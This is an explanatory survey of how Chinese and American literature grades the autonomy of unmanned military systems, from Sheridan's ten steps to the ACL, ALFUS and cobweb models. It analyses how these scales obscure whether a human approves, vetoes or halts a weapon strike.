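# Autonomy-level classifications for unmanned systems in Chinese military and industry literature

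## What an autonomy level grades, and where a human can decide

An autonomy level is a grade on an ordered scale of how much an unmanned system does without a human. "Unmanned system" here means an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submersible with nobody aboard, together with its control station and communication links. The scales usually begin at remote control, where an operator steers every movement, and end at full autonomy, where the operator assigns a mission and waits for the result. Research planners use the scales to set targets, designers to check a product against its requirements, and buyers to compare similar products.

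Chinese engineers at universities and research institutes began publishing such scales in the 2000s, and military officers and standards bodies have since added their own. The texts are proposals, journal articles and voluntary or civil standards. They do not by themselves show that any scale is an order binding on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

When a system carries a weapon, most readers want to learn from its autonomy grade whether a person decides on each strike. The grade often doesn't show this, because the scale measures something else.

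### The steps of an attack

Suppose a drone goes out to destroy a mobile radar. It searches an area, and its sensors detect an object. Software, or an analyst watching the video, identifies the object as a radar rather than a lorry with a mast. The radar is then selected from all the candidates as the one to attack, and someone approves the strike. The drone releases its weapon, and afterwards somebody assesses the damage and decides whether to attack again. The engagement runs from the decision to strike to the release of the weapon.

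*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) divides the sequence more finely, counting aiming, ranking the targets, timing the shot, homing in and detonation as separate tasks. It argues that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its own path through traffic, but the passenger chooses the destination.

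Approval is a permission, unlike searching, detecting, identifying and the other steps in the sequence, which are all tasks that engineers can automate. A designer can leave approval with a person or replace it with a rule written in advance, such as an instruction to attack any radar of a given type inside a given area. Even with such a rule, a person may still be able to call off the attack.

Under American policy, a machine can do much of the work of an attack while a person decides what to attack. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which individual targets or "specific target groups"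 it attacks. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

It also matters when the person decides. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm (many drones that coordinate among themselves) at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human approved an attack on the formation, but the Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether that approval still covers a lone tank under some trees.

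A system can give its operator the power to approve an attack or the power to stop it without giving both. A person picks the target for a fire-and-forget missile but cannot control the missile after launch. When a ship's defensive gun is in automatic mode, nobody approves each shot, but an operator can shut the gun off. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a supervised mode like this, for attacks that leave a human too little time to respond.

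### Ability and authority

The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, is a clear example of a machine that can do more than its users let it do. According to Just Security, it can recognise and track targets, coordinate with other drones and carry out the whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator, and in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort.

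That drone would rank near the top of a scale of technical ability but near the bottom of a scale of human authority, meaning a person's power to approve, veto or halt an engagement. Both grades would be right, and the users could change the second by changing the operating rules, with no visible change to the aircraft. Kania (2020) makes a related point in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that an observer can't readily tell from the appearance of Chinese equipment how far a system runs itself and how far someone controls it remotely.

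A machine with almost no ability can also act without human control. A land mine has only a simple mechanical trigger, but once a soldier has armed it, no human decides whom it kills. Scharre and Horowitz use the mine to show that a machine's complexity, the task it performs and its relationship to a human controller vary independently. A single number for "autonomy" therefore cannot describe all three.

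The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion because engineers often distinguish it from "automated" by how a machine reaches its decisions. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes automated systems as following clear, repeatable rules and working from unambiguous sensor data. In this usage, autonomous machines are those that direct themselves or learn, and whose behaviour nobody can predict just by inspecting the code. Scharre and Horowitz concede that no clear boundary separates the two, and people disagree about where a given system falls. Autonomy in this sense is unrelated to whether a machine needs permission to act, since a learning system can wait for orders and a crude rule-based one can fire without them.

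Chinese terms for autonomy don't correspond exactly to the English ones. Kania distinguishes 自动化 (automatic), 自主 (autonomous) and 智能化, usually translated as "intelligentized". She finds that Chinese military strategists and scientists write about AI weapons or intelligentized weapons more often than about autonomous ones, and some of them refer to "levels of intelligence" (智能等级). The difference may be slight, but it suggests an interest in how intelligently a weapon chooses and attacks targets, which is a measure of its ability.

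### In, on and out of the loop

Western writers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the machine does its part, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. A human is "on the loop" if the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if it continues and no one can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz define the terms this way for any function, so a drone's operator can be out of the loop for flying and in the loop for firing. For engagements, the terms mean that a person approves each engagement, supervises it and can stop it, or does neither. Chinese authors do not always use the terms in these senses.

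Just Security matches the U.S. Department of Defense's weapon categories to the loop terms. "In the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" comes closest to "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons. The first match is loose because an operator who selects a whole tank formation has met the semi-autonomous definition, even though nobody then approves the attack on each tank. The Department still classes an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous, even though the operator can override it, because it can select and engage targets with no further human input.

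As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, no American rule requires a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite one. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden local attacks are exempt. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

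### Sheridan's ten steps

Most later scales draw to some extent on a ten-step scale of who decides, the human or the computer. It came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people and computers share the remote control of undersea vehicles. The table follows Thomas Sheridan's 1991 wording, which *Evaluation methods for the autonomy of unmanned systems* (Wang and Liu, 2012) reproduces for Chinese engineers. The right-hand column applies each step to a strike.

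| Step | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses among them all |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Acts automatically after a limited time | Veto, until the time runs out |
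| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Notification |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Notification on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Notification at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Nothing |

For weapons, the most important distinction is between steps 5 and 6. A person can prevent the strike at both steps, and the computer may be doing exactly the same work. But if the operator doesn't respond, because they are distracted or the enemy has jammed the radio link, a step 5 drone holds its fire and a step 6 drone attacks. From step 7 on, the person learns of the strike afterwards, if at all, and can at best prevent the next one.

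Sheridan's steps have no separate place for halting an attack that has already begun. Later adaptations for weapons handle this differently. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, reduces the scale to five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program lists targets and a human chooses.
3. The program selects a target and a human must approve it.
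4. The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto.
5. The program selects and attacks with no human involved.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep most of this but rewrite the fourth level so that the program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override its choices and abort the attack. A supervisor whose veto expires after ten seconds has a different power from one who can abort until impact, though people describe both as "on the loop".

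Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also doubts the value of formal approval. Sharkey judges the third level unacceptable, along with the fourth and fifth, because of automation bias, in which people come to trust a computer's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it. Sharkey's main evidence is an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. As evidence against relying on a veto, Sharkey cites the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

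One laboratory study and one set of accidents show that human approval can be a weaker check than its place on a scale implies, though they can't show that it is worthless. They also show that approval depends on factors the level number leaves out, such as how long the operator has and what else is on the screen. Sharkey would accept the second level, where a human picks from a list, only if the human has time to deliberate about each target.

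Wang and Liu have a different objection. They think Sheridan's scale has some use for unmanned systems but can't be applied to them directly, because it considers few factors and often reflects only one aspect of performance. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens revised the approach by separating four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can then rank high at one stage and low at another, so the revised approach can describe a drone that finds its own targets but waits for permission before acting.

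Measuring human involvement doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and Liu describe a NASA scale for high-altitude aircraft that runs from 100 per cent human involvement under remote control to about 20 per cent for a "highly automated" aircraft and under 5 per cent at "complete autonomy". If someone armed an aircraft at that last level, the decision to fire could easily be part of the human involvement that remains.

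Chinese authors kept developing autonomy levels after the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned the idea in 2012. Scharre and Horowitz report that different writers' levels rarely match.

### Who writes the Chinese schemes

Engineers at universities, aircraft institutes and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the early schemes in conference proceedings and technical journals. These papers are good evidence of how designers think about the problem, but they carry no official force, even when the state paid for them. Wang and Liu, for example, worked at the academy's Shenyang Institute of Automation and acknowledge money from a national security research programme. The funding shows that the state wanted research on the subject, but not whether anyone adopted the result.

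Articles in military journals are closer to the people who would use the weapons. Kania names the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology as authoritative institutions whose strategists and scientists write on intelligent weapons. An article from one of them is a fair guide to what officers are debating and can foreshadow doctrine, but it is still an author's argument.

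Documents from standards bodies look the most official, and readers abroad can easily overestimate their authority. A group standard (团体标准) is a voluntary technical standard issued by an association, generally without state or military backing. Civil drone standards cover civil drones, not military ones.

A published military policy would carry real weight, but Kania knew of none when she wrote in April 2020. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had not released a policy or strategy that formally set out its plans for AI, and the PLA had "no known parallel" to the American directive. Kania thinks it very likely that the PLA's capabilities extend well beyond what open sources reveal, and the PLA could also have rules that those sources don't reveal.

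### The first papers, 2005 to 2010

Chinese engineers were publishing on the autonomous control of unmanned aircraft by 2001. Work on autonomy levels came a little later. The earliest such item that Wang and Liu list is a paper on drone autonomy by Gao J. S. and two co-authors, for a Chinese-Russian symposium in Beijing in April 2005. Gao is also the first author of three later papers on their list. The first, for a navigation and control conference in November 2007, was a preliminary analysis of foreign methods for measuring a drone's autonomy. The other two, in journals in 2009 and 2010, dealt with "autonomous control levels", the term American planners used for their ten-step drone scale.

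The subject spread quickly after that. In 2009 Yang and Zhang took the American ALFUS framework, which grades missions, environments and human interaction, and reworked it around four factors using fuzzy logic, a mathematical method for categories without clear boundaries. The Shenyang institute held a forum on autonomous behaviour in robots that August, and a committee of the Chinese automation association held a symposium on autonomous systems a year later.

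Wang and Liu judged that most Chinese research had introduced, analysed and tracked foreign work, and that the field was "still in its infancy". They singled out a few extensions of the foreign models. One was an invited paper at the navigation and control conference of October 2010, in which Chen Z. J. and colleagues proposed nine levels of autonomous control for drones. A leading Chinese aeronautics journal published it the following year.

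## The 2011 nine-level drone scale and its American model

*UAV Autonomous Control Levels and System Structure* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2011) revises an American scale, the Autonomous Control Levels (ACL), into nine levels. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory had defined the ACL's ten levels as a standard for measuring progress. The Pentagon included them in *UAV Roadmap 2000*, a 25-year plan for military drones dated April 2001, and again in its successor, *UAS Roadmap 2005*, which the Chinese paper cites.

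### The ten American levels

The 2005 plan compares the levels to the layers of an onion and gives each only a short label. The plain-language interpretations in the right-hand column below are not official definitions.

| ACL | Label | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely guided | A person on the ground directs the flight |
| 2 | Real-time health and diagnosis | The drone monitors its own systems and detects faults in flight |
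| 3 | Adapt to failures and flight conditions | It compensates for a fault, such as a jammed rudder, or for rough air |
| 4 | Onboard route replan | It works out a new route by itself, for instance around a storm |
| 5 | Group coordination | Several drones fit their movements and tasks together |
| 6 | Group tactical replan | The group changes its plan when something unexpected happens |
| 7 | Group tactical goals | The group works towards an aim, such as watching a stretch of coast, and finds its own way to achieve it |
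| 8 | Distributed control | No single aircraft or ground station directs the group |
| 9 | Group strategic goals | The group works towards a wider aim than a single task |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | Many drones run a whole operation among themselves |

Levels 1 to 4 of the scale describe a single aircraft, and levels 5 and above describe a group. Wang and Liu found the upper levels inconsistent because nobody had defined "cooperation". A group might cooperate on a ground attack or on reconnaissance, which are very different tasks.

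Some drones that look highly autonomous rank low on this scale. By 1989 Condor, an experimental American drone, could fly from take-off to landing without human intervention. Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, flew from Florida to Portugal and back in May 2000, yet *UAV Roadmap 2000* puts it between levels 2 and 3. Following a planned route, even across an ocean, is not enough for a high level. A drone must also be able to adapt when the plan fails and, at higher levels still, do so as part of a group.

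American planners used the levels to set targets. In 2001 the Navy aimed to demonstrate level 7 by 2008, while the Air Force aimed for level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013. According to Wang and Liu, NASA found ten levels too many and too specific for science missions, so it wrote a shorter scale for high-altitude drones.

### What the Chinese team changed

Two of the four Chinese authors worked at Beihang University in Beijing and two at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker. China's National Natural Science Foundation and a fund for defence laboratories paid for the work. The authors wanted a scale that would measure the progress of Chinese drones and guide their development. The abstract does not grade any Chinese aircraft on the scale.

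Chen and colleagues started from the idea that a drone replaces a pilot, so its level should depend on which of the pilot's intelligent behaviours it can take over. They analysed how human intelligence works, used that analysis to rank human control behaviour, and then compared the American levels with this ranking. Their short reference list includes a psychology paper on unconscious thought alongside engineering sources.

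The American laboratory seems to have reasoned similarly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* reports that the laboratory's researchers looked for a measure in the study of human performance, on the grounds that machines replace humans. They chose the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of how people make decisions in combat. The Chinese authors, however, used the comparison with humans to decide which levels belonged on the scale.

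They removed level 8, distributed control, because they did not count it as an intelligent activity. The abstract states this without the full argument, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose four drones are searching a stretch of sea, one runs low on fuel, and the other three have to divide up its area. A lead aircraft can work out the new division and send it to the others, or each drone can exchange messages with its neighbours until they agree. The intelligent act, replanning the search, is the same in both cases, and only the location of the computing differs. Distributed control is a way to organise a group, and it can be used for simple tasks as well as hard ones.

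This seems right about intelligence, but the deletion removes information that matters for human control. If a lead aircraft directs the group, a supervisor may be able to stop an attack by reaching that aircraft alone, whereas without a leader the order has to reach every drone, directly or through the others. A scale that leaves out how the group is organised can't distinguish these cases.

The same test might have removed more than one level. A pilot can lead a formation and change its tactics in flight, so levels 5 to 7 have fairly clear human counterparts. But strategic goals are normally a commander's responsibility, and no pilot flies as a swarm. However, the abstract mentions no other deletion, and the scale may be based on a broader idea of a pilot's intelligence than this objection assumes.

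The team also renamed the levels to reflect their military uses. The abstract does not list the nine names in either Chinese or English, and the American labels can't be used instead because the team deliberately replaced them.

The same level number may also mean different things on the two scales. If the remaining levels stayed in order, American levels 9 and 10 became Chinese levels 8 and 9. "Level 8" in a Chinese paper could then mean distributed control, on the American scale, or the level that replaced group strategic goals, on the Chinese one.

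Chen and colleagues described the technology that each level requires and proposed a modular control system to provide it. The paper's keywords include a flight management system and a mission management system. The American labels mainly name the capability to be reached, while an engineer could also use Chen and colleagues' scale as a guide to what to build next.

### Whether any level requires approval

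None of the ten American labels mentions a weapon, a target or permission. Wang and Liu interpret the scale to mean that weapons firing starts above level 3, but the labels do not require that.

Two armed drones that can replan their own routes both belong at level 4, even if one needs an operator's approval before it releases a weapon and the other attacks anything that matches its target list. On Sheridan's scale, the first would be at step 5 and the second higher.

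The labels near the top are also ambiguous. "Group strategic goals" could mean that the drones pursue goals that a commander has set or that they choose their own. *UAS Roadmap 2005* describes the top of the scale as "self-actualizing group flight", which doesn't clarify who sets the goals. Even "fully autonomous" could describe a swarm that does everything else by itself but waits for permission to fire.

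Weapons and autonomy did not go together in the American fleet of the time. The 2005 plan uses Global Hawk to illustrate autonomy and Predator to illustrate flight with a "pilot-in-the-loop", but it was Predator that carried Hellfire missiles. Ranking the two drones by autonomy would therefore give the reverse of their order by danger.

American planners treated the autonomy a drone was allowed to use as separate from its level on the scale. *UAV Roadmap 2000* said drones would need adjustable autonomy to suit different rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use their weapons, in missions from peacekeeping to full-scale combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a later Air Force plan under which humans would still be able to change a drone's level of autonomy. A commander could therefore restrict a capable group of drones to simple, closely supervised tasks on one mission and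 give it more freedom on the next, without changing its level on the scale.

Judging by its abstract, the Chinese revision has the same gap. The abstract ties each level to behaviour that a drone can take over from a pilot and does not mention approval, a veto or a way to halt an attack. Naming levels by military function could make the scale easier for officers to use, but a drone can perform a function such as attacking ground targets with or without permission.

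Comparing a drone to a pilot may obscure the question of who has the authority to attack. In a crewed aircraft, the person who finds the target often also fires the weapon, so the same person has both the ability and the authority. A drone that can find targets as a pilot does isn't automatically authorized to attack them. Even pilots often need clearance from someone outside the aircraft first.

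### A lone drone that picks its own targets

The scale puts all group behaviour above all individual skill, which gives odd results for a lone attacker. A single drone that patrols an area, looks for radars, chooses one and destroys it without contacting anyone can't get past level 4, however good it is at this, because every higher level requires a group. A team of unarmed drones that maps a forest and redivides the work when one drops out would reach level 6.

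The ordering is easier to defend as a research plan. A group of aircraft has to divide up tasks, share information and resolve conflicting assessments of the situation, which a single aircraft does not. Planners in 2001 could reasonably expect these abilities to come later. The scale was meant to measure progress, so its designers did not need to ask whether one drone at level 4 was more dangerous than six at level 6.

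Even as a research plan, though, the scale assumes that each level depends on the ones below it, and recent work makes that doubtful. Duan, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *2025年无人机热点回眸* (roughly, "Looking back at the drone highlights of 2025"), describe drones from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that flew through forests and around moving obstacles at up to 20 metres per second, using only their onboard sensors. Several of them could coordinate without communicating. Drones can coordinate like this without being able to diagnose their own faults, a supposedly more basic ability that the scale puts at level 2. The example doesn't overturn the whole order, because avoiding collisions in a group is much simpler than pursuing a shared tactical goal.

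The 2011 scale drops distributed control but keeps the other group levels, and the abstract gives no sign that it adds a higher grade for a lone aircraft. The comparison with a pilot might have supported such a grade, since a pilot who hunts alone uses as much intelligence as one who flies in formation, and sometimes more.

### ACL as a yardstick in China

Chinese engineers kept using the American scale after 2011. The best-known kind of statement estimates which level current technology has reached. *走向智能自主的无人机控制技术* ("Towards intelligent and autonomous drone control technology"; Zhao, 2017), the foreword to a special issue of the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*, gives one such estimate. Zhao Xu was a drone specialist at an air force test and training base and a technical officer with the rank of major general. Another article in the issue, *New developments on key techniques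 in UAV autonomous control* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), is dated 13 April 2017, which dates the foreword too.

Zhao calls ACL a widely accepted standard in the industry and judges that flight control systems had "basically" reached part of level 6. The foreword supports this with a short list of abilities:

- diagnosing faults in individual components and reconfiguring the system to cope with them, which corresponds to levels 2 and 3
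- replanning a route on board in real time, which is level 4
- tactical coordination within a swarm, which fits level 5 and perhaps part of level 6

Most of the list therefore supports a claim to the lower levels. The claim to level 6 depends on the last item, but the foreword gives no aircraft, test or swarm size. Zhao also refers to the technical level "currently achievable" without limiting this to China. Saying that PLA drones had reached level 6 in 2017 would overstate Zhao's estimate. Because the estimate concerns flight control, it doesn't show who would approve an attack.

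Zhao dates the scale to 2002 and says it is based on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, although the Pentagon had already published ten levels in 2001. Zhao may have had a later version in mind. If so, two writers who both cite "ACL 6" might mean slightly different things.

In the foreword, Zhao argues that further progress required more intelligence in flying, in decision-making and in swarms, with intelligent flight as the foundation for the other two. This structure suits the lone attacker described above better than a single scale does, because a drone could advance in decision-making without advancing in swarming. In 2017 Zhao, an air force engineer, still saw drones that judge for themselves how to carry out their missions as a future development, and expected them to greatly change an arrangement then centred on the ground station.

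Other engineers had more modest priorities at about the same time. In *Requirement and Development Analysis of UAV Autonomous Control Technology* (2016), He, Li and colleagues at a drone-making institute in Xi'an examined how people actually used drones. They concluded that the important near-term needs were better situational awareness and better adaptation to failures, the second of which is level 3. The special issue also gave plenty of space to basic problems. Zhang and colleagues, for example, identified obstacle avoidance, fault tolerance and cooperative control as the key techniques. These priorities are consistent with Zhao's estimate, since a laboratory can demonstrate part of level 6 while ordinary drones still struggle with level 3, but they suggest that the estimate described the most advanced work.

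The search for a good scale continued after the Chinese revision of 2011. In *Review of UAV Autonomous Grade Evaluation*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) still called evaluating drones' autonomy a new challenge for judging their combat effectiveness.

The 2017 estimate is too old to be much use as a guide to more recent technology. The same journal published a review in 2025 by a team led by Duan Haibin, the Beihang professor who organised the 2017 special issue. The review gives no ACL grade but reports particular results, such as a planner that guides a dense swarm of a thousand drones in simulation, each drone choosing its next movement from a prepared library within milliseconds. Duan and colleagues describe drone control as moving from carrying out instructions to making decisions.

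Researchers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan missions and interpret what a drone sees. Connecting such a model directly to the flight controls is risky because it can make up information and respond too slowly, so engineers combine it with more conventional systems. The review's conclusion also lists unsolved problems, including drones that cooperate without really acting as a single unit.

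Duan and colleagues' most direct military evidence from China is the first public formation flight of the GJ-11, a stealth attack drone, with the crewed J-20 stealth fighter. They treat the flight as a test of a concept in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft find and strike targets together. They do not describe how the two aircraft would share the work, or whether the fighter's pilot, an operator on the ground or the drone itself would decide to fire.

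## The 2012 cobweb model, which grades each function separately

In their 2012 survey, Wang and Liu proposed grading a machine's functions separately instead of giving the whole machine a single level. They called this the cobweb model and drew the grades as a polygon across a set of spokes. Under this model, a lone radar-hunting drone, which the American ACL scale caps at level 4, could have a high grade for attack and a low one for collaboration.

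### Why one ladder was not enough

Wang and Liu argue that autonomy depends on the mission, so they call a drone's level relative, not absolute. For example, a drone might photograph a bridge without help but need constant help to attack a convoy, and a scale with one number per aircraft can't record that difference.

They also think simple scales leave out too much. NASA's scale for high-altitude drones, for example, relies on how much of the time a person is involved, which can be misleading. *Autonomy Evaluation Methods for the Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a 2015 review by Li, Tang and colleagues, reports that Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving car Navlab 5 crossed North America in 1995 and drove 2,797 of the 2,840 miles (more than 98 per cent) autonomously. But people still worked the brake and the throttle, so the figure mostly measures steering.

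Other engineers calculate autonomy with a formula. Wang and Liu describe one that Curtin and colleagues devised for underwater robots, which Li and colleagues write like this:

A = C × (S / E)^−i × (t / T)^−j

A is autonomy and C is task complexity. S/E is the share of message traffic that consists of control commands, t/T is the share of mission time spent under control, and i and j are preset exponents. Autonomy rises as either share falls. If both exponents are 1, halving the control traffic doubles the score.

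This could be reasonable for an underwater survey, but it works badly for weapons, because permission to fire is a very short message. If two armed boats made identical ten-hour patrols and only one had to ask before firing, their scores would be almost the same.

Wang and Liu's interpretation of the ACL scale also caps lone aircraft. They take the levels below 3 to mean remote control. The first combat acts, such as firing weapons, come above level 3, and a single aircraft's fire control peaks at level 4. They consider a joint attack by many machines the highest form of combat. Their example is the X-45, an experimental American combat drone for which planners had set a goal of level 3.

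The X-45 supports this interpretation only weakly, because this combat drone falls right on the boundary. Predator also carried missiles, though a pilot flew it remotely. The interpretation makes more sense as a development plan, in which engineers make a drone able to cope with faults and rough air before they arm it.

### ALFUS and its three axes

American officials and engineers had already tried to grade autonomy with more than one number in their framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The working group behind it first met in July 2003 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out the group's models after 17 workshops.

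They explain the need for several axes with a washing machine. It runs a whole cycle without human help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because the job is simple and the inside of a drum holds few surprises. ALFUS therefore has three axes:

- **Mission complexity** covers things like the number of subtasks, the amount of collaboration and how much the system has to replan as it goes.
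- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles, jamming and enemy fire. One proposed measure divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would work. In an open field every move works and the ratio is 1. Where no move works, it is infinite.
- **Human independence** covers the share of the mission during which a person intervenes, the share of the plan that a person wrote, the operator's workload and the kind of instruction the operator gives, from steering to assigning a whole mission.

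To grade a system, evaluators break its mission into small tasks, score each task on the relevant measures, and combine the scores step by step into a mission score for each axis.

Wang and Liu adopted much of the ALFUS definition of autonomy but objected to the scoring. They asked how to measure each factor and choose the weights, and whether the final score should be an average, a maximum or a minimum, since different choices can give different results.

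Huang and colleagues had themselves left these questions open. They said that, until better guidelines existed, evaluators should give each measure a weight of either zero or one. Yet their illustration of a software tool uses a weight of 1.2. In it, a subtask, moving to a standoff position, scores 6 on one measure and 8 on another, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. The example is only a sketch, but it shows how much the result depends on the unsettled question of how to weight and average the scores.

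They also saw that an average is sometimes the wrong choice. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly probably can't carry out complex tactics, however good its tactical software is, so they would use the lower of the perception and tactics scores.

One of their own examples shows what happens when someone adds up the axes. The totals are all 15, so the averages are all 5:

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
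|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The first system ranks equal to the others by average, above them by minimum and below them by maximum. Huang and colleagues considered a single index for all three axes and thought it probably too simple to be useful. The axes also overlap. Enemy fire, for instance, makes both the mission and the environment harder, so adding the axes could count it twice. Li and colleagues likewise object that the three factors are not always independent.

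### How to build a web

The first step in the cobweb model is to choose the key technologies that determine a machine's autonomy. Each becomes a spoke from a common centre. Wang and Liu give several possible lists, including an American one with planning and decision-making, sensing and understanding, detection and diagnosis, networking and collaboration, and human-robot interaction. The evaluator then grades the machine from 1 to 9 on each spoke and joins the marked grades to form a polygon, which replaces a single overall grade.

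The model avoids the weighting problem by not combining the grades, but the evaluator must still choose the spokes. Wang and Liu call the model universal, but a submersible may need a spoke for energy and propulsion that a small drone's web leaves out, which prevents a direct comparison of the two webs. They advise evaluators to adapt existing lists to the case. In 2023, Chang and colleagues were still discussing how difficult it is to develop sets of indicators for drones.

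Wang and Liu suggest drawing the nine grades from technology readiness levels, a scale NASA introduced to manage space projects. At level 1, researchers have observed only the basic principles of a technology. At level 3 they have shown that the concept can work, at level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the technology has worked in actual use. Chinese engineers had already applied the scale to underwater weapons and missiles, and another author had suggested using it for spacecraft, so many readers would have known it.

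But readiness and autonomy are different. A radio link for steering a drone by hand can be at level 9, since such links have worked for decades, but it gives the drone no autonomy. Experimental software that picks its own targets might be at level 3. Wang and Liu say that the grades indicate a technology's maturity, yet they call them autonomy levels in their example. "Attack 2" could therefore mean that a drone does little of the attack by itself, or that its attack technology is still only a concept.

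### Two drones with the same average

Wang and Liu illustrate the model with an imaginary drone, shown as drone A in the table below. Drone B is a second invented example with the same average.

| Function | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | 3 |
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 1 |
| Attack | 2 | 5 |
| Collaboration | 3 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.2** | **2.2** |

The drones have the same average autonomy level, but drone B is much better at attacking than at identifying what it sees, which is a worrying combination in a weapon. On its web, the attack spoke extends well past the others.

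Such coincidences are common, because five spokes with nine grades each give 59,049 possible webs but only 41 possible averages. For example, 210 different webs average exactly 2.2. The minimum doesn't distinguish the two drones either, since the lowest grade for both is 1. The maximum separates them, at 3 and 5, but doesn't show which function received the 5.

Weighting the functions would separate drones A and B but make other pairs tie. If attack counts three times as much as the other functions, drone A scores about 2.1 and drone B scores 3. The choice of three times rather than twice would also need a justification.

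The web can also mislead people who judge it by its size, because its area depends on which spokes are next to each other. The area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring grades. In the order above, that sum is 22 for drone A and 17 for drone B, so A's web looks bigger. Swapping the reconnaissance and attack spokes leaves A at 22 but raises B to 25, even though neither drone's grades have changed. It is safest to read the individual grades, which a table shows just as well.

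Wang and Liu don't combine the web's grades into a single score, but others might. Li and colleagues, three of whom worked at Chinese military universities, present the cobweb model in a review for engineers who build autonomous ground vehicles. They list it among the methods that weight separate grades to get a result, which would bring back the problem the web avoids. Their review shows that academics at military institutions knew the model, but not that the PLA used it.

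### What the attack and interaction spokes leave out

A high attack grade would mean that a drone's attack technology is mature, but it wouldn't show whether the drone may use that technology without human approval. Drone B's web would look the same whether the drone was at step 5 on Sheridan's scale, where it needs that approval, or at step 10, where it ignores human input.

The interaction spoke seems more likely to reflect human authority, but the meaning of a high grade on it is unclear. It could mean that the drone has excellent displays and links, which would help a person supervise it closely, or that the drone hardly needs a person. ALFUS had a similar problem with its third axis, originally called "human robot interaction". The working group renamed it "human independence" so that a higher score would mean more autonomy, as on the other two axes. Wang and Liu list human-robot interaction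 as a technology and grade technologies by maturity, so the first meaning fits their model better. Even then, a high grade wouldn't show whether a person must approve a strike, because a perfect link could carry requests for permission or just reports of what the drone has already hit.

The model's definition of autonomy, which refers to completing a mission successfully and efficiently "while minimizing human involvement", also counts a required approval against a system in the same way as an operator having to correct its steering. This is sensible for most engineering purposes, because a robot that constantly needs rescuing isn't much use. But a commander may want an approval step even if the machine never needs help.

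ALFUS includes human approval but combines it with other measures. On its summary scale for human independence, a system belongs in the middle band if a human approves its decisions, sets its tactical goals and interacts with it for 36 to 65 per cent of the time. If a drone's operator spends two minutes of a ten-hour patrol approving one strike, the interaction takes up about 0.3 per cent of the mission, which fits the top of the scale, while the approval fits the middle. Averaging the two would hide the fact that the drone can't fire without permission.

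The terminology volume of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) records that the working group had discussed a better distinction, which would divide semi-autonomous operation into "by permission" and "by exception". A system working by permission usually means one that acts only if a person agrees, and one working by exception acts unless a person objects, which is the difference between steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale. The group left the proposal unresolved, thinking that the division might be too detailed for a list of operating modes but could be very useful for describing how human interaction affects autonomy levels.

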